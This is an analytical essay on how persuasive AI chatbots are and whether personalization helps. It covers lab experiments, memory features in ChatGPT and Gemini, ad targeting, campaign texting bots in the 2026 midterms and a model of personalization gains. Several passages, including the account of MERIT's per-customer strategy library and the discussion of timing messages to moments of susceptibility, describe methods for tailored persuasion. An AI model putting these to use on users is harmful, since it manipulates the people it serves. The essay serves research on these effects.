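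In the expert study, limiting the AI's replies affected more than the number of facts they contained. Short, slow replies may also seem less helpful or leave less room to explain a point, and participants enjoyed these conversations less. The number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness among the groups of persuaders, but this figure compares group averages, and only four of the groups were human.

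The earlier experiments contain another sign that the number of claims is not the whole explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive by using a reward model to choose among candidate replies. This added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for about

$$1.15 \times 0.30 \approx 0.35 \text{ points}$$

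which leaves nearly two points to explain. The rate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply exactly here, but the gap is large. The reward model probably also picked better claims, or better ways of putting them.

A correlation between persuasion and the number of claims doesn't show that all claims are equally useful to every listener. Even if AI persuades entirely by supplying information, a persuader with more details about the roofer might choose better information for him. To test this, researchers would have to compare facts chosen for the person with facts chosen for a general audience, keeping the number of facts the same.

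Defenders of the small-gains view can reasonably reply that the personalized version of the reward model chose replies with the participant's whole profile available, and the gain was still less than a point. This is strong evidence that profiles of that kind add little, but it doesn't rule out that a model could choose better with months of records.

They could also argue that an AI that makes many claims doesn't need to select them for each person. If it makes 37 claims in 14 minutes, it will probably mention whatever matters most to a given person, even without knowing in advance what that is. But then personalization should be more valuable when the AI has to be brief, as in a text message or a spoken answer. The expert study didn't combine its length limit with personal data, so it doesn't test this. The null results for GPT-4's short messages count somewhat against it, although the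 profiles contained little information.

### Persuasion beyond political attitudes

Coppock limits his argument to persuasive information, but people can also be persuaded by group cues, which tell them what others like or unlike them believe. Coppock imagines a progressive listening to a conservative uncle argue for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. The uncle's arguments make the progressive slightly more willing to fund other border security, but less favorable to the wall itself, which is now more closely associated with people they disagree with. The same cue could make a conservative like the wall more. A persuader that knew someone's loyalties could therefore choose whom to quote, even if the facts themselves moved everyone in parallel.

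Persuasion may also affect actions differently from attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action, and in which effects on attitudes and behavior could be uncorrelated. In their fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The AI, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised 10.8 pence more per person than the canvassers did. So information can change behavior when it is about the action's results. The AI used the same basic strategy with everyone, and the experiment had no personalized version, which might have raised more.

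Research on advertising gives more reason to expect gains from tailoring. Carrella and colleagues call the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established", though the advertising experiments mostly collected ratings.

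## The case that laboratory personalization is too thin to tell

The gains from personalization may also be small because the models had little information about each person. Participants typed a few facts about themselves into a form, and the model had one chance to use them. If the profiles were too thin, the experiments can be sound and still be weak evidence about an assistant that someone has used for years.

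### The exchange in PNAS

In 2024 Jacob Teeny of Northwestern University and Sandra Matz of Columbia University responded to Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment with a letter in *PNAS*, which had published the experiment. They argued that researchers need to understand "when", not "if", generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion. Both had worked on *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports the seven advertising experiments in which people tended to prefer ads that fitted their personality.

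The letter warned against treating the null result as conclusive evidence that AI can't improve personalized persuasion. In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and pointed out that, in their article, they had expected studies with stronger models or different designs to find effects that their own study had missed.

Teeny and Matz also argued that GPT-4 hadn't personalized the messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted this too, describing their evidence of personalization as marginal, though statistically significant. This matters because if the tailored and generic messages had been nearly identical, the experiment couldn't have found a gain however useful tailoring is. But GPT-4 evidently did write something different when it had a profile, because on sanctions against China the tailored messages did 4.65 points worse than the generic ones.

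The main disagreement was about which personal data the experiment used. Teeny and Matz said a null result was "expected" because the experiment used "simple sociodemographics" instead of the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research. Hackenburg and Margetts found this puzzling. They replied that decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender strongly shape people's attitudes, votes and receptivity to messages.

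A fact about someone can predict their opinion without predicting what would change it. In Coppock's experiment, party predicted opinions on the flat tax well, yet the same article shifted Democrats' and Republicans' opinions by similar amounts. The same may be true of psychological traits. An extravert may prefer an ad written for extraverts, but that doesn't mean extraverts and introverts would be persuaded by different arguments about NATO.

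Hackenburg and Margetts's final point was that their experiment was large and measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cited, including the advertising experiments and the work of Simchon and colleagues. They were right, but measuring attitude change well with a thin profile doesn't show what a rich profile would do. Their experiment used demographic data, and the studies on the other side used psychological data but relied mostly on ratings, so neither side had tested how rich data affects attitude change.

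In an interview with the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and Margetts discussed the personality estimates and browsing histories that campaigns can get from outside companies. Hackenburg thought these were unlikely to help much if basic facts about a person didn't, but he added that people shouldn't take his word for it.

### What the experiments have left out

Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, start from what they call the identification-customization challenge, in which a persuader has to find out what matters to each person and then produce a message that fits. Generative AI can help with both. Their framework classifies experiments by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the personalization, and how the message reaches people.

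The six projects described earlier cover only a small part of this range:

| Design choice | In the six projects | In a long-term assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Questionnaires and short written answers | Past chats, files, email and other accounts |
| Type of data | Demographics, political views or a personality trait | Also behavior, and preferences that emerge over time |
| Complexity | One trait, or at most about a dozen facts | Many details, which the system combines and updates |
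| Delivery | One message, a few ads or one short conversation | Repeated conversations over months or years |

None of the six used both behavioral records and repeated conversations, and none let the model use what it had learned about a person in one session to persuade them in the next. Even the advertising experiments, whose results favor tailoring, mostly matched messages to a single trait. Teeny suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) that AI could tune a message to several traits at once, such as a tendency to think about bad outcomes and a wish to prevent harm. He also thinks demographic information may be too broad to be very useful.

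More data about recipients won't necessarily make messages more persuasive. Teeny warns that people may find too much personalization creepy. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) describes cases where matching a message to its recipient backfired. In May 2026, Teeny still considered AI more useful for targeting people with ads than for personalizing messages.

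### What deployed assistants hold

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024. At first it worked like a list of notes, which ChatGPT mostly wrote when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws information from past chats, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a more capable version, first to paying users in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, this version combines information from many conversations and revises it over time without the user asking. In one of its examples, someone planning a work trip gets an itinerary built around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and hotels with strong air conditioning, preferences ChatGPT remembered from earlier travel planning.

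By late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. There is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can refer to in a user's chat history, but ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail or search the history for every response. Users can correct what it remembers or turn memory off.

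A system that has data about a user may still not use it well. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own scores, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. ChatGPT's memory is improving quickly but still makes many mistakes, and these scores measure whether it helps the user, not whether it helps persuade them.

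Google can draw on an even wider range of its own products. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence as a test version for paying users in the United States. Its assistant, Gemini, could already remember past chats by then. According to the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #152*, users can let Gemini connect information from Gmail, Google Photos, Google Search and YouTube history. The feature is off by default. Mowshowitz had found that Google's connections to its own products failed at anything beyond basic tasks, so access to a decade of email may be less useful in practice than it sounds.

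OpenAI also uses chat data to choose ads. It began testing them in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August 11 had launched them in countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They appear only on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October, explains that if users turn on personalized ads, the system can use their past chats, memory and earlier responses to ads. Personalized ads weren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. In August, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before their past activity affected the ads. If they don't opt in, the system uses the current topic and a few basic facts such as rough location.

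OpenAI's rules also keep the user's profile from the advertisers who write the ads. Its ad system chooses among ads that advertisers submit, and OpenAI states that this system is separate from the chat model and doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, and can't see anyone's chats or memories. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reports that by November 2026 some advertisers could also sponsor their own chatbots inside ChatGPT. But when someone contacts an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only the messages that person sends it. Advertisers therefore write ads without the rich profile that the ad system uses to choose among them. This is microtargeting, whereas the laboratory experiments tested personalized content.

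The rules also exclude politics, the subject of most of the experiments. As of October 2026, ChatGPT carried no political ads and no ads near political conversations. The thin-profile argument therefore applies most directly to shopping, where the laboratory evidence was already more favorable to tailoring. The argument could still matter for politics through ChatGPT's ordinary answers, since OpenAI warns that memory can include sensitive information that users share.

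### Inferring what people never said

A system with a long history of interactions with a user could infer things the user never wrote on a form. Suppose someone asks about refunds every time she books a trip, wants to hear the worst reviews first and keeps returning to what could go wrong. Each habit reveals little alone, but together they suggest she cares a lot about avoiding losses. An assistant arguing for a pension plan could then emphasize what she would lose by waiting.

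OpenAI already infers practical needs in this way. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes a user who asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The ad system may search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", even though the user never connected the two questions. If personalized ads are on, the system can also consider information that OpenAI classes as nonsensitive from the user's past conversations.

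Inferring that someone wants hiking shoes is very different from inferring which argument would change her mind, and OpenAI doesn't describe its ad system doing the latter. Teeny raises the possibility that a chatbot could even prompt people to reveal information that would help target them.

### Choosing the moment

Experimenters decide when participants read a message, usually straight after a questionnaire. An assistant that someone uses every day can wait.

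OpenAI already tries not to show an ad in ChatGPT until the user's goal is clear, its engineers told AdExchanger in *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. Someone planning a trip to Yosemite who has already booked a hotel might see an ad for hiking shoes instead of one for another hotel. The system can also show no ad at all.

Another OpenAI product, an always-on assistant called dots, makes suggestions without being asked. In December 2026, Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reported that one OpenAI employee's dot had learned his family's tastes and suggests an outing every Sunday. OpenAI says it doesn't use information from dots to target ads, though it hasn't ruled out putting ads in the product.

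These systems look for moments when a suggestion would be useful. They would need much the same information to time a message for when someone is easiest to persuade, for example by raising a political party's energy policy on the day a large electricity bill arrives. This use is possible but undocumented.

### Learning what works

A deployed system could also try one approach, record the response and choose a different approach next time. In a single laboratory session, a system has little chance to do this and can't observe what the person does a week later.

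OpenAI already does a version of this for ads. It uses a person's past interactions with ads to help decide which ads to show them, and in March 2026 it reported that relevance was improving "as we learn from feedback". But it doesn't describe learning which arguments work on a particular person.

*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for selling car insurance that does keep track of persuasion strategies. The system works through a customer's past conversations and produces three possible replies at each turn. A second model scores the replies, and the system saves the best one in a library for that customer, with an explanation of why it succeeded. It also records the customer's trust, earlier concessions and which strategies worked. When the customer returns to renew a policy, the system adds the relevant entries to the model's instructions, so the model needs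 no further training.

The researchers used a simpler form of feedback to create the conversations for testing this system. For each customer, a weight $W(s,s')$ represents the seller's tendency to follow strategy $s$, such as a logical appeal, with strategy $s'$, such as an emotional one. The probability of choosing $s'$ next is

$$\pi(s') = \frac{W(s,s')\,m(s')}{\sum_{s''} W(s,s'')\,m(s'')}$$

where $m(s')$ is a language model's judgment of how well the strategy suits the current moment. The same model then scores the exchange from 0 to 1. If the average over the last five turns is above 0.8, the weight for the step just taken rises by 0.005, and if it is below 0.4, the weight falls by the same amount. Over many conversations, the seller comes to favor the sequences that went well with that customer.

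MERIT scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with two different models, better than the memory systems that Kirti and colleagues compared it with. But the customers were 60 invented personas, and language models wrote most of their replies. Similarly, in *Ψ-Bench* (2026), which also uses simulated clients, models were significantly more persuasive when they could read the client's full profile. These results are weak evidence about people, because a simulated client acts out its profile and will tend to favor arguments that fit it. A real person may care about safety and still find the argument about price more convincing.

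Real people also provide less feedback. Suppose one approach persuades a particular person 10% of the time and another 12%. A system would have to try each about 3,800 times to distinguish them reliably by the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% level). If the success rates were 20% and 60%, about 20 attempts each would be enough. A system can start favoring the better approach before it is certain, but it can't learn small differences from a few dozen conversations with one person.

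A deployed system could get around this by learning from its other users which approaches work on people with similar histories. ChatGPT has many to learn from, reaching 1.2 billion people a week according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). But this only helps if people with similar histories also respond similarly. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was already trained on tens of thousands of other people's conversations, and giving it profiles added less than a point. Those profiles were short, so richer data might still add more.

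Feedback is much better in shopping than in politics. An advertiser can see how many people bought the shoes. When an assistant argues for a higher pension age, the only evidence that a user changed their mind is the user saying so, and people may agree with a chatbot just to end the conversation.

### What would count against this view

The obvious objection to this view is that no null result can refute it, because its defenders can always say that the profile should have been richer, the model stronger or the contact longer.

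Researchers have already made a similar move once, turning to conversation when tailoring didn't improve single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that tailoring might do better there. It did produce a gain in conversation, but at 0.43 points the gain was far too small to support the more dramatic claims about personalization. It is reasonable to propose next that memory was missing, since the conversation experiments didn't test it, but each such move makes the view that laboratory personalization is too thin to tell a little less credible.

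It helps to separate the claim that we can't yet tell how much rich profiles add from the claim that they add a lot. The cautious claim is about the state of the evidence, and a good experiment with rich profiles would settle it either way. The bolder claim makes predictions that could turn out wrong:

- Psychological or behavioral information should produce a larger gain than the same number of demographic facts, with the same model, issue and measure of attitudes. If it doesn't, Teeny and Matz's explanation of the 2024 null result fails.
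- An assistant should be more persuasive with a user's own history than with an equally long history from someone else. Otherwise the match between the history and the person isn't what helps.
- If the system learns from feedback, its advantage over a generic persuader should grow over repeated conversations, and shrink if someone erases its memory.

Defenders of the bolder claim would have to say in advance how large a gain they expect and what they count as "rich", which has no agreed definition. A gain of 3.5 points from a year of someone's conversations would match the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, and personalization would then deserve as much attention as post-training. If the gain stayed near half a point, thin profiles could no longer explain why the laboratory gains are so small.

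## The case that laboratories overstate persuasion of every kind

Experimenters pay participants to attend to an AI's arguments, but people outside the laboratory can ignore such arguments. Even an assistant with years of data about someone can't persuade them if they ignore it, so lower attention may outweigh anything a deployed system gains from richer data.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change minds but calls this the "easy" part. Simon says that getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already have is harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered for long, information-dense conversations and trust the AI by default. Tadepalli also thinks that their willingness to take part suggests weakly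 held beliefs. This is doubtful because people who take surveys for money have a reason to take part however strongly they hold their beliefs.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) places current AI between a typical person and a typical professional persuader. This is lower than the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, since AI beat champion debaters in them. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world, with moderate uncertainty. But part of the gap comes from Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships and capturing attention as well as winning an argument.

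### Receiving and accepting a message

The most careful version of this view comes from Chen and colleagues, who take their distinction between receiving and accepting a message from the political scientist John Zaller. If $r$ is the share of the target audience who receive the message and $a$ is its average effect on those people, then

$$\text{average effect on the audience} = r \times a$$

as long as the message doesn't affect anyone who never receives it. Forced exposure sets $r$ to 1, so an experiment measures only $a$. It can inflate $a$ as well, because participants have instructions to concentrate, while someone watching an ad at home may be half listening.

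Chen and colleagues first measured $a$. In late 2024 they assigned 5,198 Americans to talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. Both the chatbot and the teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared a newer Claude model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and again found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

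Most of the experiments on personalization measured opinions immediately after the message. Given the fall from 13 points to 5, they would overstate any lasting change even if everyone outside the laboratory paid attention.

### The price of attention

Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to persuade a voter outside a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median guess was about 14%, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduces the five-week effect to 0.05 points. At 5 cents per view, each persuaded voter would cost $100.

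The researchers bought ads on Meta inviting people to talk to the chatbot. The first campaign cost $199.74 and brought in 55 people who typed at least one statement. The second offered $1 for a conversation and brought in 102. If the whole five-point effect carried over, each persuaded voter would cost $74 with the first method and $53 with the second. Recruiting through Prolific would lower the cost to $48, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

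These figures make chatbots look cheaper than ads, but they depend on discounting the video's effect by 99% and the chatbot's not at all. At the median guess of 14%, the ad would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure as a cautious assumption about ordinary campaigning, and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Participants recruited on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more than those who came through Meta.

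The response to the ads is more informative than the prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, 73 made at least two statements to the chatbot, or about 0.9%. If each conversation had the full five-point effect, the average lasting effect on everyone who saw the ad would be

$$0.0088 \times 5 \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

A more persuasive model would help with only one of the two steps. In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that newer models did beat campaign ads under forced exposure. On the tuition question, four models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. But the researchers had again paid the participants to talk, so the experiments don't show that better models are better at starting conversations.

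### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

For the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters, who were not paid to listen. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) quotes the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, who explains that a human almost always writes and sends the first text. The AI takes over when the recipient replies, so it usually does little to get their attention.

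Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and only 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more. The first number comes from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which reports on Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients had a back-and-forth conversation with the bot. The 1.7% is therefore the share who had a conversation, and may leave out people who replied only once.

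The second number comes from Marty Santalucia, not Parsi's campaign. Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm that provides such bots, told CBS News that 10–20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour. In July, KERA News had reported the same 10–20% as the share who exchange ten or more texts, which could take much less than an hour.

Vector's totals suggest that conversations are about as rare as in Parsi's campaign:

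| Sender | Texts sent | Conversations | Conversations per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | About 400 | 1.7 |
| Vector, by July | 2.5 million | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Vector, later in the year | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 | About 1.2 |

KERA News also reports that 5–10% of people respond, which is several times higher. The numbers could be compatible if many replies are one-word refusals, or if the total counts several texts to the same person. All of these numbers come from people who are selling something or trying to win an election.

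The texting campaigns provide some evidence of how many people a chatbot can reach, but almost none of whether it changes their minds. Another vendor, Convos, scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, but without a control group the scores can't show whether the bot raised anyone's support. Besides trying to persuade voters, Parsi used the conversations to find those who disagreed with him, and he then called many of them himself.

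### AI advertisements and election results

Campaigns also spent heavily on ads made with AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 such ads by early September, with spending of just under $80 million. The researchers relied on news reports, AI disclaimers and signs of AI in the pictures, so they describe their total as an undercount. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that they had found close to 300 ads and more than $187 million of spending by the last weekend before the vote.

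More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, but the Democrats won decisively. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists from both parties describe the ads as forgettable or not pivotal. One ad showed Democrats in bronze armor hiding inside a Trojan horse, and the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle suggests that this kind of absurdity was one reason the ads didn't work.

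This is weak evidence about the laboratory findings, because the ads used AI mainly to make pictures and video. An invented scene with a Trojan horse has little in common with the laboratory conversations, in which a model answers someone's objections with dozens of facts.

We also can't tell from an election result whether the ads failed, because the losing candidates might have lost by more without them. Ken Paxton's Senate race in Texas shows how misleading it can be to judge AI ads by results. He won the Republican primary after an AI-generated ad supporting him showed his opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. He lost the general election after his campaign and supporters made several deepfakes of the Democrat, James Talarico. Judged by results alone, AI ads would seem to have worked in the primary and stopped working by November.

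Tadepalli makes a better argument by comparing the election results with the polls. If AI ads had produced a late swing to the Republicans, the polls should have missed part of it, and Republicans should have done better than their polling. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against a large late swing. But polls taken while the ads were running would already include much of their effect, and pollsters can also be wrong about who will vote.

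The larger problem is that even a very persuasive chatbot would be invisible in such figures. Suppose a campaign texts every voter, has conversations with 1.7% of them, and moves those people by 10 points, close to the laboratory average. The average shift across all voters is then

$$0.017 \times 10 = 0.17 \text{ points}$$

The four-point polling error is more than 20 times larger. Ten points is also high for an election, because people seem harder to move on candidates than on policies. CBS News describes an experiment before the 2024 presidential election in which chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Kamala Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Donald Trump. We would therefore expect no visible swing whether or not the laboratory effects hold for people who do talk to the bot. The lack of one supports the claim that AI reached few people, but not that it failed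 to persuade those it reached.

Foreign influence operations also suggest that laboratories overstate persuasion. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts active before the midterms drew attention mostly from within their own circles. However, it is hard to learn how persuasive a post is if hardly any real users see it. Some operations may also have escaped detection, and the more successful ones have good reason to stay hidden.

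### Personalization and the first reply

The same multiplication shows how little personalization inside a conversation would add for such a campaign. If it raised the effect by 0.43 points, as in the large conversation experiments, the average across all voters would rise by

$$0.017 \times 0.43 \approx 0.007 \text{ points}$$

If the campaign instead doubled the share of voters who have a conversation, from 1.7% to 3.4%, the average would rise by 0.17 points. To produce the same increase, personalization would have to add 10 points to the effect of each conversation, more than 20 times its measured gain.

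In Parsi's campaign, 17 more conversations from the same 23,000 texts would have had the same total effect as a 0.43-point gain in each of the 400 conversations. Personalization might therefore matter most in the first text. A voter who ignores a message about "the issues facing West Virginia" might answer one about the closure of her local hospital, an advantage that an experiment with forced exposure would not measure.

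Some evidence suggests that changing the opening offer can have large effects. When Chen and colleagues added a $1 payment to their invitation, their ad spending fell from $3.63 to $0.94 per conversation, although the payments offset much of the saving. They ran the two campaigns one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random. The result suggests that a payment can change response rates by large multiples, but not that using a profile to personalize the invitation could do the same.

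People who reply only because of a better opening may also be harder to persuade than those who would have replied anyway, or may already support the candidate. Any advantage could fade as other campaigns copy it, since a text about the local hospital stands out less when several candidates have sent one. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it.

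### When people come to the assistant

The main reply to this argument is that a deployed assistant often doesn't have to win anyone's attention. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a minimum-wage increase would eliminate jobs is already paying attention, and may read the answer more carefully than a paid participant would. For that person and question, $r$ is close to 1 without forced exposure.

Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* cites a Pew finding that 79% of Americans under 30 at least occasionally see AI summaries when they search. Its own test shows that this attention doesn't necessarily help campaigns. When asked what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey, would do about healthcare, Google's AI cited none of his own pages but did cite two organizations that had endorsed his opponent.

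The reply therefore applies much more strongly to whoever controls the assistant than to an outside campaign. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that malicious actors who gained control of such systems could exploit people's reliance on them for political information. Tadepalli considers only direct persuasion and deliberately excludes the case of an AI that controls a platform, so the failures of campaign bots and fake accounts aren't evidence against this possibility.

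Long use also changes the cost of persuasion. In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them, but thought that keeping people talking long enough would be expensive. That would be true for a campaign that had to pay for every conversation, but an assistant's users keep coming back because they find it useful, and some pay for it.

Even so, people who use an assistant every day may rarely ask it about any issue on which someone wants to persuade them. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet hasn't agreed to hear about sanctions on China, and might stop trusting an assistant that brought them up. So the audience for any particular argument is much smaller than the number of users, and is better estimated by the number who ask about the issue.

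The midterms also provide little evidence about the effect of detailed personal data, because campaigns seem to have used little of it. Convos' bots drew on speeches, press releases and other campaign material, and got their information about voters mainly from what the voters typed. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NPR that he expected ads aimed at individuals based on their online behavior to be "the next iteration". The disappointing results of 2026 therefore mostly concern generic persuasion, and don't show whether behavioral data would help a campaign get more people to answer.

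## How much people differ in what persuades them

Personalization can increase persuasion only to the extent that people differ in which messages persuade them. A simple model quantifies that limit and shows why a small gain in an experiment can mean either that the profiles were poor or that people respond similarly.

### The most that personalization can gain

Suppose a persuader has $k$ messages that argue for the same policy. The effect of message $j$ on person $i$ is

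$$\text{effect}_{ij} = a + m_j + d_{ij}$$

where $a$ is the average effect over all people and messages, and $m_j$ is how much better or worse message $j$ works than the average message. The last part, $d_{ij}$, belongs to the pairing of this person with this message. An argument about the strain of physical work might be no better than average for the public as a whole but move a roofer by three extra points, and those three points are his $d$. The standard deviation of $d$, called $s$, measures person-by-message variation.

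Some people are also easier to persuade than others, whatever the message. That would change the effect of every message on a given person by the same amount, so it can't help anyone choose which message to send that person.

To keep things simple, assume that the messages are equally good on average. A profile then helps by predicting $d$. If it explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in $d$, its predictions have a standard deviation of $s \times R$. The persuader sends each person the message with the highest prediction, and the expected gain over sending everyone the same message is

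$$\text{gain} = s \times R \times E(k)$$

where $E(k)$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For five messages it is about 1.16.

The formula assumes that the pairing effects are normally distributed and that a person's $d$ for one message is unrelated to their $d$ for another. The second assumption fails when messages make similar arguments, because someone who likes one will tend to like the others. A correlation of 0.75 between the predictions for each pair of messages would halve the gain.

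With five messages and $s = 2$ percentage points, a profile that explains a tenth of the variance gives

$$2 \times \sqrt{0.1} \times 1.163 \approx 0.74 \text{ points}$$

A profile that explains half the variance gives a gain of 1.64 points, and perfect knowledge gives 2.33. The gain is proportional to $R$ rather than $R^2$, so a profile that explains only 10% of the variance gives almost a third of the possible gain. Richer data can still help a lot, but each further increase of the same size in the variance explained adds less than the one before.

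### Similar people or weak profiles

Now suppose that people are much more alike, with $s = 0.8$, but that the profile is much better and explains 62.5% of the variance:

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.625} \times 1.163 \approx 0.74 \text{ points}$$

An experiment would find the same gain in both cases, but a deployed system would have much more room to improve in the first. Perfect knowledge would raise the gain to 2.33 points in the first case and to only 0.93 in the second.

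The same ambiguity affects the 0.43-point gain in the large conversation experiments. The models there weren't choosing among five fixed messages, so the formula gives only a rough illustration, but the gain would fit $s = 2$ with a profile that explains about 3% of the variance as well as it would fit $s = 0.5$ with a profile that explains about 55%. In the first case, a year of someone's conversations might make the gain several times larger, while in the second, no amount of data could raise it above 0.58 points. Those who expect small gains everywhere are in effect assuming a low $s$, as we would also expect from parallel updating, while those who call laboratory profiles too thin are assuming a low $R$.

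Researchers can't settle this by measuring $s$ directly. They would need to know how the same person would respond to each message from the same starting point, but watching one ad can change how that person responds to the next. Experiments therefore compare groups of people and detect only the differences that correlate with a recorded trait, so they can estimate $s \times R$ but not $s$.

### When one message is best for most people

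Real messages differ in how persuasive they are on average. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested on the Swayable platform in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents. The study used the complete archive, so campaigns couldn't select only the flattering results.

| Races | Average effect on vote choice | Spread between ads (SD) |
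|---|---|---|
| Below presidential level, 2018 | 2.3 pp | 1.5 pp |
| Below presidential level, 2020 | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

This spread is in $m$, the part of the effect that is the same for everyone, so a persuader can exploit it without knowing anything about the audience. By the same reasoning as before, a campaign that could identify the best of five ads like those of 2018 would gain about $1.5 \times 1.163 \approx 1.7$ points over running a typical ad. In the presidential race, the gain would be about 0.35 points. Tests are never perfectly accurate, so the real gains would be smaller.

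A good generic message leaves less for personalization to add. If message A is better than message B on average, a profile is useful only for people whose preference for B is strong enough to outweigh the difference. The next table shows the gain over sending everyone A when there are just two messages and $s = 2$:

| A's average advantage over B | Gain when the profile explains 10% of the variance | Gain with perfect knowledge |
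|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 pp | 1.13 pp |
| 1 pp | 0.06 pp | 0.70 pp |
| 2 pp | Less than 0.01 pp | 0.40 pp |

If A has an advantage of one point, the weak profile would lead the persuader to choose B for only about 13% of people, with an average expected benefit for them of just under half a point. Perfect knowledge would lead the persuader to choose B for about 36%. So when one message is clearly better on average, a thin profile adds almost nothing, while a rich one keeps much of its benefit. This gives some support to the view that thin profiles can't show what rich ones would do, provided that $s$ is large enough that there are differences for a rich profile to detect.

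Climate messaging may be a case where one message suits most people. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) describes a conjoint survey of a representative sample of British adults. In this kind of survey, researchers randomly vary several parts of a message to see which ones people favor. The post concludes that campaigns can shift attitudes with broad appeals that resonate with most people, and don't have to emphasize different things to different people. But a message that appeals to most people can still be the wrong one for a sizable minority. The value of personalization depends on how large that minority is and how much better another message would work on it.

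### Matching ads to people by machine learning

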